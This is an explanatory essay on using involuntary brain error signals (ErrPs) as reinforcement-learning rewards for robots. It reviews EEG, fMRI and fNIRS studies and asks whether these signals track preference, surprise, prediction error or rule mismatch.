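# Do Involuntary Brain Responses Reveal Preferences or Only Violated Expectations?

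## How does a brain response become a reward for a machine?

When people notice a mistake, their brains react involuntarily within a fraction of a second. Engineers who build brain-computer interfaces (systems that turn brain activity into commands or feedback for a machine) have worked on detecting this reaction since about 2000. More recently, several groups have used it to train robots and software agents, because it lets a person give feedback just by watching. But the reaction may mean that the watcher disliked what happened, or only that they did not expect it.

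Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup past a wine glass. It can take a close route, which nearly brushes the glass, or a wide route around it. The user dislikes the close route (value -1) and likes the wide one (value +1). The arm doesn't know these values, so it has to infer them from the user's reactions.

### Detecting a perceived error

Most of this work relies on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. EEG tracks changes from one millisecond to the next, but it is noisy because the electrodes also pick up eye movements and unrelated brain activity. Psychologists studying the response to an event therefore repeat the event many times and average the recordings. A robot that has to learn from each movement must instead use single recordings.

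Roboticists are interested in the error-related potential (ErrP), an EEG pattern that appears within about half a second after a person notices an error. According to *Errare machinale est* (2014), a review of how brain-machine interfaces use these signals, people who press the wrong key in a fast reaction task show a negative wave over the front and centre of the head about 50 to 100 milliseconds later. A positive wave follows farther back on the head, and researchers have linked its size to whether the person is aware of the mistake. When people learn of an error from feedback, the negative wave comes 200 to 300 milliseconds after the feedback.

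Similar waves appear when people watch another person or a machine make the error. The approach depends on this because the user of the robot arm only watches the arm. But the signal tends to be weaker in people who only monitor a device than in people who control it.

To use the response, a machine needs a decoder, which is a classifier that estimates from one stretch of brain signal whether the person perceived an error. Researchers build one by collecting many stretches of EEG, labelling each "error" or "no error", and adjusting the classifier until its output matches the labels. The classifier then returns a probability for each new stretch. The experimenter, who knows which movements the machine got wrong on purpose, normally supplies the labels without asking the viewer.

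### From a probability to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a machine tries actions and receives a number, the reward, for what it did. It gradually changes its policy, its rule for choosing actions in each situation, to collect as much reward as possible. Somebody has to decide what earns the reward. A sparse reward arrives only at rare moments, such as when a robot arm finishes its task. It is easy to specify, but an arm that starts out flailing may never finish the task and so never learn. A dense reward arrives all the time, for instance for staying near a good path. The arm learns faster, but an engineer has to know the good path in advance, write it into the reward, and repeat this for each new task. A person who reacts to every movement might supply a dense reward without that engineering.

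Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, built a system of this kind for a simulated robot arm. A stretch of an observer's EEG goes into the decoder, a small neural network, which returns *p*, the probability that the observer perceived an error. The reward from the brain signal is

*r* = 1 − *p*.

Suppose the decoder returns 0.8 after the cup nearly brushes the wine glass and 0.1 after it goes wide. The arm then receives a reward of 0.2 for the close route and 0.9 for the wide one, and over many trips it will gradually shift toward the wide route. Kim and colleagues combine this reward with task rewards for success and for avoiding collisions, and a weight sets how much the brain signal counts. The learning algorithm stores each movement with its reward so it can learn from the same experience more than once.

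Their robot arm had to pick up a red can and set it down at a marked place without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a green bottle or some bread. They trained it with three kinds of reward. The sparse reward was given for success, with a penalty for collisions. The dense reward also favoured staying close to an optimal path. The brain-based reward used the EEG of 12 people, with separate training runs for each person. Each run lasted 150,000 time steps, and the figures below are averages for the last third of training. Path efficiency is the length of the ideal path divided by the length of the path the arm took.

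| Reward used in training | Success rate | Path efficiency | Deviation from ideal path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Dense | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Brain-based | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

The brain-based reward beat the sparse one, under which the arm never learned the task. Kim and colleagues call its performance comparable to that of the dense reward, which is generous for 39% against 54%. However, results varied so much between runs (standard deviations of 0.39 and 0.45) that the gap is hard to interpret. The decoders were mostly right 70% to 90% of the time, and the arm learned something even from the weaker ones. Raising the weight on the brain signal from 0.1 to 0.7 improved learning further. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a 2025 master's thesis by the first author, Kim, describes the same system with the same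 figures, so it does not count as a replication.

The paper describes this as learning the user's "implicit spatial preferences", such as a liking for clearance around objects. But the researchers decided beforehand what counted as a good path. They assumed that people typically prefer some clearance, which is plausible, and did not report asking the 12 participants which path they would choose.

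### Where the brain signals came from

Kim and colleagues took their EEG data from an existing dataset, for which they cite Ehrlich and Cheng (2018), *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials*. In that experiment, a square appeared at the left, right or top of a screen, and the participant pressed the matching arrow key. A small humanoid robot in front of the screen then turned its head either toward the square or deliberately in a wrong direction. In a parallel version, a cursor moved instead. Ehrlich and Cheng recorded 13 people and analysed 11, while Kim and colleagues report 12.

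So the decoder learned to detect errors from a robot that looked the wrong way. Kim and colleagues describe these actions as ones that "violated expected behavior". A wrong head turn was incorrect, went against what the participant had just asked for, and was probably unwelcome, since it added to an error count in the corner of the screen. In half of the blocks it was also the rarer event. Training on such data doesn't show which of these properties the decoder detects. The experiment also included nothing like a cup that passes too close to a glass, where the robot does its job correctly and a person objects only to how it does it.

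In practice, a decoder trained on one task may also work poorly on another. Ehrlich and Cheng could tell the robot's correct head turns from wrong ones in 69% of trials, against 91% for the cursor. When they trained a decoder on the cursor and tried it on the robot, it detected only about 35% of the robot's errors. They advise against moving a decoder to a new task without recalibrating it. They also leave open whether their results extend to correct actions at unexpected moments, or to cases like the wine glass, where correctness depends on the person's own interpretation.

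Replaying old recordings also meant that nobody watched the simulated arm while it learned. The 12 people had reacted to something else, years earlier. Some rule must therefore have matched their recorded responses to the arm's movements, but the paper does not describe it. That rule determined which movements counted as errors, without any input from viewers. The experiment is decent evidence that a signal this noisy can guide learning, but not that people's brains register an error when a robot passes too close to things.

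### Earlier and later systems

The first uses of the ErrP were more modest. In one experiment described in *Errare machinale est*, two people steered a cursor by imagining movements, and the system moved the cursor back whenever it detected an ErrP, which cut the share of wrong moves from about 30% to under 9%. The system corrected only single mistakes, and the people had indicated what they wanted through their imagined movements.

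Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, went further by making the decoded response the only reward. (This is a different Kim, at a robotics centre in Bremen.) People made hand gestures, a robot arm moved left, right or forward, and the arm had to learn which gesture meant which movement. It received a reward of 1 when the decoder detected no error response in the person's brain and 0 when it detected one. Seven people worked with a simulated arm and seven with a real one. The decoder reached a balanced accuracy of about 90%, and the real arm chose the right movement in 92% of trials. Here people did watch the machine as it learned, and they judged it against a meaning they had in mind themselves, so this study tests the principle better than the 2025 system does. The task still had a right answer, though, because each gesture stood for a particular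 movement.

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) had five people watch a software agent play simple grid games. When they added the decoded brain responses to the game's own reward, the agent learned 2.25 times faster. In another version, viewers watched only a small batch of games before training began, which required about 76% fewer judgments than having a viewer judge every step. A decoder trained on one game also worked fairly well on another. This is more encouraging than the result with the cursor and the robot head, although the games are much more alike. To make the case against buttons, Xu and colleagues asked online workers to label an agent's moves by key press. With 1.5 seconds per move, the workers flagged only 53% of the wrong ones, even after the researchers excluded everyone who skipped more than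 half of the moves. Online workers are not ideal to compare with laboratory volunteers, but the complaint about buttons seems fair.

The latest work uses functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines infrared light through the forehead and measures changes in blood oxygen. It tolerates movement better than EEG does, but the blood response lags events by five to seven seconds. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people who watched or steered agents in three simulated tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from the signal how well the agent was doing. The average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 67% for good against bad performance and 46% for three grades of performance.

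A follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), used brain recordings from 21 people to guide the training of a simulated robot. The signal helped most when it adjusted the robot's estimates of how much an action would eventually pay off, and a little when it changed which stored experiences the robot learned from. Adding it to the reward, as the 2025 EEG system did, made almost no difference. The gains shrank as the researchers added noise to the decoder, which suggests that the signal itself produced them. However, the labels described how close the agent came to near-optimal play, and the researchers acknowledge that these "are not guaranteed to reflect the participant's true judgment".

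### Evaluation or expectation

People who build these systems usually describe the response as a kind of judgment. The Bremen group treats it as an implicit measure of how the human evaluates the robot's actions, and argues that brain activity may carry judgments that people find hard to put into words. Others do not separate judgments from related ideas. In an early report on the fNIRS project, *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance*, Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues (2025) anticipate machines that align with "human goals, expectations and preferences", as if one signal could measure all three.

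Expectations, preferences and endorsed evaluations are different things. An expectation is how likely the user thought an event was. A user who has seen the arm take the route close to the wine glass fifty times expects it to do so again, but may dislike it as much as ever. A preference is the user's own ranking of the possible outcomes, here the wide route above the close one, and it need not change with what the arm usually does. An endorsed evaluation is a judgment of good or bad that the user stands by after considering it. A user who winces at the close route might learn that the arm has made ten thousand such trips without touching a glass, decide that the route is fine, and no longer endorse the reaction.

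Suppose the arm takes the close route for weeks, then swings wide for the first time, and the user is surprised but pleased. If the ErrP tracks evaluation, the decoder should detect no error, and the arm should receive a reward near 1. If the ErrP tracks expectation, the decoder will detect an error, and the arm will receive almost no reward for the route the user prefers.

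## What might the response be measuring?

That pleasantly surprised user's brain response could plausibly reflect any of four quantities, each with a short formula. Let *o* be the outcome, here the route the arm takes, *p*(*o*) the probability the user gave that outcome beforehand, and *v*(*o*) the value the user places on it.

Surprise is −ln *p*(*o*), the negative natural logarithm of the probability. It is zero for an event the user was certain would happen, and it grows as the event becomes less likely. The formula contains no *v*, so good and bad events of equal probability are equally surprising.

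Signed prediction error is *v*(*o*) − E[*v*], where E[*v*] is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The error is positive when the outcome is better than the user expected and negative when it is worse.

Mismatch means that the outcome conflicts with a goal or rule the observer has adopted. In the simplest version, *m*(*o*) is 1 if the outcome conflicts with it and 0 if it doesn't. The observer need not care much about the goal or rule. Ehrlich and Cheng's participants had little personal stake in where a small robot looked, but they had accepted that it was supposed to look at the square.

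Evaluation is *v*(*o*) itself, whatever the user expected.

Two users might both dislike the close route (−1), like the wide one (+1), and accept the rule that the arm should keep clear of the glass, and differ only in what they expect. User 1's arm usually goes close, so User 1 expects the close route with probability 0.9. The expected value is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (+1) = −0.8, so a close trip gives a signed error of −1 − (−0.8) = −0.2. User 2's arm usually goes wide, so User 2 expects the wide route with probability 0.9. The expected value is +0.8, so a close trip gives a signed error of −1 − 0.8 = −1.8.

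| User | Route taken | Surprise | Signed prediction error | Mismatch | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expects close) | Close | 0.11 | −0.2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 (expects close) | Wide | 2.30 | +1.8 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 (expects wide) | Close | 2.30 | −1.8 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 (expects wide) | Wide | 0.11 | +0.2 | 0 | +1 |

For User 2, the close trip is surprising, worse than expected, against the rule and unwelcome, so all the possible explanations predict the same response. This is the usual laboratory case, in which a machine mostly works and occasionally makes a mistake.

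For User 1, a decoder that tracks surprise would report an error on the wide trip, as it would for the pleasantly surprised user. A signal that tracks signed prediction error would be strongly positive for the wide trip but only slightly negative for the close one, where it would be a ninth as large as for User 2. In recordings as noisy as single-trial EEG, a decoder could easily miss that small negative signal, and User 1 would seem content with an arm that keeps nearly brushing the glass. Of these quantities, only mismatch and evaluation are the same for both users.

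### Why rare errors cannot settle the question

A decoder trained only on people in User 2's position may be detecting rarity, badness, rule-breaking or a mixture, and the same is true of one trained on Ehrlich and Cheng's robot. Recording more people or making the decoder more accurate doesn't help distinguish these properties, because they always occur together in the data.

Research on dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another, has a similar problem. In *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics*, Caplin and Dean simulated an existing experiment and calculated three quantities for each trial: the reward itself, and the prediction error under two different models of how people learn. The three curves were nearly identical. A brain area that followed any one of them would therefore correlate with the other two, so a correlation with prediction error is poor evidence that the area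 computes it.

A researcher could learn more by making errors common. If the arm takes the close route with probability *q*, the surprise of a close trip is −ln *q* and its signed prediction error is −2(1 − *q*). As *q* rises from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9, surprise falls from 2.30 to 0.69 to 0.11 and the signed error shrinks from −1.8 to −1.0 to −0.2, but the evaluation stays at −1. So a response that is just as strong when close trips are common must track something other than surprise or signed prediction error. If the response shrinks, either one could explain it.

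Rare successes can distinguish a response to surprise from a response to signed prediction error. When the arm nearly always goes close, a wide trip has a surprise of 2.30 and a signed error of +1.8. If the response tracks surprise, the wide trip should produce the same response as a rare mistake, but if it tracks signed prediction error, the response should go in the opposite direction. If the two routes are equally likely, both have a surprise of 0.69, so any difference between the responses must have a cause other than surprise.

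All of this assumes that the researcher knows what the user expects. Most studies infer a participant's expectation from how often an event occurs. Rawls, Miskovic and colleagues (2020) do this in *Feedback-Related Negativity and Frontal Midline Theta Reflect Dissociable Processing of Reinforcement*, but acknowledge that expectations on a particular trial probably depend on more than frequency. An arm might go close on only one trip in ten but always speed up first, and a user who has noticed this won't be surprised when it goes close. Researchers can instead ask people, before some of the trips, which route they expect. Asking which route they would like also gives a measure of *v* that doesn't depend on the researcher's assumptions.

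Separating mismatch from evaluation also requires a rule that goes against what the user likes. Suppose the user prefers a wide route but is told to watch for any departure from the close one because the job is urgent. A wide trip then breaks the rule but pleases the user.

### What will happen and what should happen

Part of the problem is easy to miss because "expect" has two meanings. Someone who expects rain is making a prediction, while someone who expects guests to knock is stating a requirement. When Kim and colleagues describe the robot's wrong head turns as violating "expected behavior", the phrase could mean either.

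In her work on social norms, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri similarly distinguishes empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what other people will do, from normative expectations, which are beliefs about what other people think one ought to do. The user's own view that the arm should keep away from the glass is closer to what she calls a personal normative belief, but the contrast between "will" and "should" still applies.

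User 1 predicts that the arm will go close but thinks it should go wide. A wide trip violates the prediction, and a close trip violates the requirement. For User 2, a close trip violates both.

A response to the broken requirement is closer to a preference, because its cause doesn't depend on how often the arm makes mistakes. But people adopt requirements they don't care about, such as the instructions for an experiment. They also have preferences without requirements. For example, someone may prefer the blue cup without thinking the arm was wrong to bring the red one.

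Rawls and colleagues asked 51 students to press a button quickly when a target appeared. A cue beforehand showed whether the student could gain points, could avoid losing points, or had nothing at stake. The students then got feedback on whether they had been fast enough. The researchers measured the feedback-related negativity, the negative EEG wave that follows news of an error. It differed between success and failure when points were at stake, but not when nothing was. So failing at the task, even though failure was relatively rare, was not enough to produce the effect.

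The researchers interpret the wave as an unsigned prediction error, the size of the gap between the outcome's value and the expected value regardless of direction, or |*v*(*o*) − E[*v*]|. Unlike surprise, this error depends on something being at stake. If the user valued both routes equally, the unsigned error would be zero however rarely the arm took one of them, while the surprise could still be large. The researchers say this interpretation is disputed. They can't resolve the dispute with their own data because they adjusted the time limit so that students succeeded on about two-thirds of trials, which made failure the rarer outcome throughout.

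They also measured a brain rhythm of 4 to 8 cycles per second at the same electrode and around the same time. This rhythm did differ between success and failure when nothing was at stake, but not when students were trying to avoid a loss. A decoder that is given a whole stretch of EEG receives both signals and may use either, so its output may not correspond to any one of the four quantities.

### A test for signed prediction error

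One of the four candidates has a formal test, which came from research on dopamine. In experiments by the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and colleagues in the 1990s, a thirsty monkey heard a tone and then received fruit juice. At first, its dopamine neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkey had learned that the tone predicted juice, the neurons fired at the tone instead. If the juice then failed to arrive, their activity dropped. Many researchers concluded that dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it predicted. Others think it signals how striking an event is, whether good or bad.

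These theories are hard to test because both the reward and the prediction are hidden from the experimenter. Experimenters usually assume that reward is proportional to money or juice, assume a model of how expectations form, and look for brain activity that matches the result. If the match is poor, either the theory or the assumptions may be wrong. Defenders of a rival theory can also adjust their definitions until they fit the data.

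Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Dopamine, Reward Prediction Error, and Economics*, asked what patterns a signal must show if it is a reward prediction error, whatever counts as reward and whatever the subject expects. They borrowed this approach from the economics of choice. Economists cannot observe how much satisfaction a person gets from an apple, but they can check whether someone who picks apples over pears later picks pears over apples, which no fixed ranking could explain.

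In this setup, a person holds a lottery *p*, which gives each prize some probability, and then learns which prize *z* came up. The signal δ(*z*, *p*) is the brain's response to getting prize *z* from lottery *p*. It counts as a reward prediction error if prizes and lotteries can be assigned reward values so that the response rises with the prize's value, falls with the lottery's value, and is the same whenever the person gets exactly what they expected. Three axioms follow from this definition.

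Under the prize axiom (Caplin and Dean call it coherent prize dominance), the ranking of the prizes can't depend on the lottery:

if δ(*z*, *p*) > δ(*z*′, *p*), then δ(*z*, *p*′) > δ(*z*′, *p*′).

Under the lottery axiom (coherent lottery dominance), the ranking of the lotteries can't depend on the prize:

if δ(*z*, *p*) > δ(*z*, *p*′), then δ(*z*′, *p*) > δ(*z*′, *p*′).

Under the no-surprise axiom (no surprise equivalence), all fully predicted prizes produce the same response. If *e*<sub>*z*</sub> is the lottery that is certain to deliver *z*, then

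δ(*z*, *e*<sub>*z*</sub>) = δ(*z*′, *e*<sub>*z*′</sub>).

*Axiomatic Models in Economics and Neuroscience* (Dean, 2010) gives a more memorable picture, a graph of the response against the probability of winning, with one line for wins and one for losses. The lines must not cross, they must slope in the same direction, and the response to a fully expected loss at one end must equal the response to a fully expected win at the other. When there are only two prizes, a signal can be described as a reward prediction error if and only if it meets all three conditions. With more prizes, the proof needs further technical conditions.

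The robot arm fits this setup if the two routes are the prizes and the arm's habits are the lotteries. Surprise violates the prize axiom, because the wide trip gets the bigger response when the arm usually goes close (2.30 against 0.11) and the smaller one when it usually goes wide. It violates the lottery axiom for the same reason. But it satisfies the no-surprise axiom, since any certain event has a surprise of zero. Evaluation satisfies the prize and lottery axioms, because it always ranks the routes the same way and doesn't depend on expectations. It violates the no-surprise axiom, because a fully predicted close trip scores −1 and a fully predicted wide trip scores +1.

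| What the signal tracks | Prize axiom | Lottery axiom | No-surprise axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Signed prediction error | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Mismatch with a rule | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Evaluation | Holds | Holds | Fails |

Caplin and Dean use similar reasoning to separate prediction error from salience and from plain reward. The axioms can't distinguish a broken rule from a real dislike, because mismatch and evaluation have the same pattern.

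### What happened when researchers ran the test

Rutledge, Dean and colleagues (2010), in *Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model*, applied the axioms to people gambling during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of nearby brain activity. Participants could win or lose $5 on lotteries whose chance of winning was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. Testing the no-surprise axiom requires the lotteries at 0 and 100 percent. Twelve people provided usable data from a total of 2,975 trials. Each played with real money and took home between $100 and $230.

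Activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex satisfied all three axioms. The striatum, deep in the brain, receives much of the brain's dopamine. Activity in the anterior insula, a fold of cortex at the side of the brain, violated the axioms, so it could not be a reward prediction error, whatever values are assigned to rewards and expectations. Rutledge and colleagues suggest it may reflect something like the salience of the outcome.

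The failure is more informative than the passes because the no-surprise axiom requires two responses to be equal, and with noisy recordings it is easy to find no difference between them. Dean therefore concludes only that the researchers can't reject the theory based on the data from the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. Blood oxygen is also a slow and indirect measure of what dopamine does. In *Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error*, Caplin (2010) suggests that the response in the nucleus accumbens may combine two separate signals that differ in timing and size.

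A later experiment is more relevant to the ErrP because it used EEG, and its recordings were fast enough to separate such signals. Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues (2012), in *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error*, recorded EEG and magnetoencephalography (MEG, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces) while 17 adults gambled for £1 a time. About 200 milliseconds after the outcome, the MEG showed one signal for whether the person had won and a separate one for how probable the outcome had been. At about 320 milliseconds, a signal combined the two in the way the axioms require. The EEG showed a clear feedback-related negativity, but the responses to wins and losses that make it up did not meet the axioms.

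The MEG search was exploratory and used a lenient statistical threshold, and Talmi and colleagues warn that other brain waves can distort the separate win and loss signals in EEG. Still, the sequence suggests that the brain may respond at different times to whether an outcome is good or bad, how likely it was, and whether it was better or worse than expected, all within the half second that an ErrP decoder examines. Which of these responses the decoder picks up would then depend on its training data.

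Involuntary responses outside the brain show yet another pattern. *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning* (Liu, Linnell and Bach, 2026) measured sweating, pupil size, heart rhythm and breathing in people who saw cues that predicted an unpleasant electric shock. It pooled eight earlier studies with 264 participants and added a new one with 29, in which different cues meant a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of a shock. All four measures responded strongly to the shock and more weakly when an expected shock didn't come. None varied with the probability of a shock as a signed or unsigned prediction error should. Of the four candidates, evaluation fits this best, although a shock acts on the body directly and the reaction may involve no judgment. No cue was always followed by a shock, so the researchers could not test the no-surprise axiom.

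### From a prediction error to a preference

If the ErrP passed all three axioms, it would contain some information about preferences, because the prize axiom guarantees a stable ranking. The wide trip would get a better response than the close one, whatever the arm's habits. The expectation cancels out when one signed error is subtracted from the other, so for both users in the table the gap between the errors is 2, the same as the gap between the values.

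But the cancelling works only when the expectation is the same on both trips. A close trip that User 1 expected gives −0.2, and a wide trip that User 2 expected gives +0.2. If both responses came from one person at different times, a machine comparing them would detect almost no difference between a route the person dislikes and one they like. To recover the value, it would have to add the expected value back in, which requires its own estimate of what the person expected. By contrast, a signal that tracked evaluation would fail the no-surprise axiom and be easier to learn preferences from.

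The size of the gap also means less than it seems to. Caplin and Dean, in *The Neuroeconomic Theory of Learning*, show that the axioms determine only the order of the rewards. If values of −1 and +1 fit the data, so do 0 and 1,000. An arm that has to trade clearance around the glass against a slower delivery needs a measure of how much the user minds each, which a ranking doesn't provide. Inferring the distances between rewards from the signal requires the stronger assumption that the response depends only on the arithmetic difference between the reward and the prediction.

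A pass also doesn't show that the person would choose what the signal ranks highest. Caplin and Dean treat this as a separate condition, which requires the person to pick, from any set of options, the one with the highest reward as calculated from the brain signal. Rutledge and colleagues could hardly have tested it in an interesting way with their gamblers, since everyone prefers winning $5 to losing it. Caplin himself asks whether the "beliefs" and "rewards" the method produces are what people ordinarily mean by those words. A project at a Max Planck institute in Tübingen, *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, set out to compare preferences inferred from activity in the striatum with people's choices. Its undated summary reports pilot data on choices from 55 people, with the brain imaging still under way.

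Dopamine also appears to signal errors in predicting things that carry no reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine release in rats that were learning which neutral cues go together, before any cue was linked to food or another reward. Release in the striatum followed the rats' errors in predicting the neutral cues, as well as their later errors in predicting reward. Dopamine release in rats is very different from EEG in people watching a robot. But if a similar signal contributes to the human response, the arm could trigger that response by doing something the user didn't predict and has no feelings about.

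## When unexpected and wrong are pulled apart, which does the brain follow?

In most experiments with robots, the mistakes are the rarer movements. Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, reviewed 13 studies that used people's ErrPs to improve work with a robot. In seven of them, the researchers programmed mistakes to occur at random in 20% to 35% of trials. If viewers' expectations match those rates, a mistake that happens in 20% of trials has a surprise of 1.61, against 0.22 for a correct movement. At 35%, the figures are 1.05 and 0.43. A decoder trained on any of these datasets could therefore do well just by detecting the less common event.

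In the other six studies the mistakes arose on their own, for instance while a robot was still learning. This is more realistic, but it doesn't solve the problem. In one game, a humanoid robot chose one of three objects and the person had to guess which one from the robot's gaze. People guessed right 33% of the time at first and 70% to 90% of the time after 10 to 40 trials, so wrong guesses were twice as common as right ones at the start and less common by the end. But over the same trials people also got used to the robot, and the robot adjusted its behaviour to them, so a change in the brain response could have several causes.

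Researchers in this field also tend to treat "unexpected" and "wrong" as the same thing. In one study, a robot arm stopped without warning in 33% of trials. A sudden stop is surprising, but it isn't obviously a mistake. In another study, people tried different ways of steering an industrial arm around positions where its movement becomes awkward. They preferred the more predictable way, which also produced weaker ErrPs. We would see this result whether the response tracked preference or surprise.

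To separate the two, an experiment needs both right and wrong actions, including some of each that viewers expect and some that they don't. The unexpected right action matters most because it is what the user sees when the arm finally swings wide after weeks of passing close.

### Knots that unexpectedly come out right

Schiffer, Krause and Schubotz (2013), in *Surprisingly Correct*, used videos of an actress tying sailing, climbing and fishing knots to create all four combinations of expected or unexpected and right or wrong. A knot is clearly right or wrong, and a wrong one does no harm. The actress had practised the wrong versions as much as the right ones, so her errors looked natural.

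Volunteers first learned 16 knots, with about ten hours of practice at home. They then watched the actress tie them in coloured ropes. They saw each combination of knot and colour five times, and she tied it either correctly every time or wrongly every time. For example, she might always tie the red bowline wrongly and the blue cleat hitch correctly. A viewer would then know both how to tie a bowline and that this actress would tie the red one wrongly.

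To check that people formed the intended expectation, the researchers ran a separate experiment with 18 people. They stopped each video half a second before the right and wrong versions diverged and asked whether the actress would make an error. People tended to predict the ending they had seen before. This tendency was weaker in people who were good at spotting errors, and the people whose brains were scanned were better at this than the group of 18. The scanned group may therefore have had weaker expectations than the researchers intended.

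In the fMRI scanner, viewers now watched the actress tie half of the familiar combinations the other way, and only had to judge how many steps each knot had taken. The researchers analysed data from 15 people and looked at medial frontal cortex, the inner surface of the front of the brain, where earlier studies had found responses to other people's errors. Activity there rose both when a knot unexpectedly went wrong (test statistic 3.46) and when one unexpectedly went right (2.56), and the threshold for each was about 1.75. Both kinds of unexpected knot also raised activity in a nearby spot taken from the earlier studies, where wrongness alone made almost no difference (0.23 against a threshold of 1.72).

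This is good evidence that surprise alone can activate the area, but weaker evidence that wrongness has no effect. The researchers found no significant effect when they searched the whole brain and corrected for the number of places they had looked, so the finding depends on examining a chosen region. A test of whether wrongness changed the effect of surprise just missed significance (p = 0.051), which is hard to interpret with 15 people. Wrong knots also raised activity in other regions towards the sides and back of the brain, although the researchers used a lenient threshold, so the viewers' brains did seem to respond to wrongness even if this area did not.

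Albrecht's (2022) dissertation, *Modulators of the Processing of Own and Observed Actions*, describes a study in which Desmet and colleagues had people watch someone use a device. Medial frontal activity was highest after unexpected bad outcomes and after random pictures unrelated to the task, lower after mistakes in using the device, and lowest after correct use.

### A player who doesn't know he has been tricked

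The EEG evidence comes mainly from a shell game. In *Mediofrontal event‐related potentials following observed actions reflect an action prediction error* (Kobza and Bellebaum, 2013), 16 people watched a virtual player try to track a ball hidden under one of two shells. On ordinary trials the player could follow the ball, so viewers expected him to point to the correct shell. On trick trials the viewers could see the ball change shells but the player supposedly couldn't, so they expected him to point to the empty one. He was right half of the time in both conditions, so neither choice could be surprising because it was rare.

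Kobza and Bellebaum measured a negative wave over the front and centre of the head, in the period when the response to observed errors usually appears. The wave was larger after unexpected choices than after expected ones, whether or not the choice was correct. So when the tricked player pointed to the ball anyway, the correct choice produced the larger wave in viewers. The study did not settle whether this wave is the usual response to observed errors or a separate one.

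But another explanation doesn't involve surprise. The viewer may take the player's side and register what the player would consider a mistake. A player who points to the ball after a trick has lost track of it, because everything he saw should have led him to the other shell.

| Trial | Player points to | Correct? | Did viewers expect it? | Right, given what the player saw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
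| No trick | Shell with the ball | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No trick | Empty shell | No | No | No |
| Trick | Shell with the ball | Yes | No | No |
| Trick | Empty shell | No | Yes | Yes |

The experiment separated surprise from correctness, but the last two columns are identical, so surprise was confounded with another factor. A later study with the same game found some support for the rival explanation, because viewers who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire produced larger waves after choices that were mistakes from the player's point of view.

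Albrecht and Bellebaum (2020), in *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions*, tried to separate these two explanations by having the shells swap either slowly (850 milliseconds per swap) or quickly (255 milliseconds). When the shells move fast, the player often has to guess. A wrong guess is still a mistake for the player, but viewers have less reason to be surprised by it. If the wave reflects the player's mistakes, speed should not affect it, but if it reflects surprise, the difference in the wave between expected and unexpected choices should shrink when the shells move fast.

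The researchers recorded 38 people and analysed data from 33. Each watched 420 trials that ended in a choice by the player. Another 48 trials stopped early, and viewers said which shell they expected him to choose, a direct measure of expectations that few studies include. Viewers predicted a correct choice more often on ordinary trials than on trick trials, by about 35 percentage points with slow shells and about 15 with fast ones. Speed therefore changed expectations, though mostly on the ordinary trials.

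The EEG results were less clear. The researchers had predicted an effect like the one in their earlier work, on a wave between 250 and 420 milliseconds after the choice, but it didn't appear. An earlier wave, at about 160 milliseconds, did change with the trick, the speed and whether the choice was correct. With slow shells, unexpected choices produced larger early waves, but only in viewers with high empathy scores. With fast shells, the choices that viewers had called more likely tended to produce the larger waves instead.

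Neither explanation predicts a reversal. Albrecht and Bellebaum suggest that viewers compared fast trials with slow ones and, without realising it, underrated the more likely choice when the shells moved fast. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the data, and it conflicts with what the viewers said they expected. Across all conditions, choices that viewers had rated as more likely were followed by slightly smaller early waves (p = 0.034). Empathy explained nothing further once the analysis accounted for these expectations. The researchers conclude that the wave reflects expectation rather than the player's mistakes, but they urge caution because they had predicted a later effect and because studying individual differences in so small a sample can produce false positives.

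The later wave did show an effect the researchers had not predicted. When the shells moved fast, the wave was larger after wrong choices than after correct ones, whether or not there had been a trick. So the same recordings contain an early signal related to expectation and, when the outcome was hard to predict, a later signal related to error.

In a second experiment, reported in Albrecht's dissertation, expectations estimated for each trial did predict the size of a later wave. Empathy again affected the expectations but explained nothing more about the wave. Surprise is therefore the better supported of the two explanations, although the evidence comes from a few studies in one laboratory. The same group later argued in *Slip or fallacy*, a study of pianists, that expectation may completely account for the effects of right and wrong found in earlier studies of observed actions.

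### A hand that usually misses the glass

The strongest evidence against that view comes from an experiment in which mistakes were the usual outcome. Pezzetta, Nicolardi and Tidoni (2018), in *Error, rather than its probability, elicits specific electrocortical signatures*, seated 25 people in a small room with virtual scenes projected on its walls. Each person watched a virtual arm, which seemed to extend from their own shoulder, reach for a glass on a table. Every reach lasted one second and was the same for the first 700 milliseconds, and then the hand either closed on the glass or missed it.

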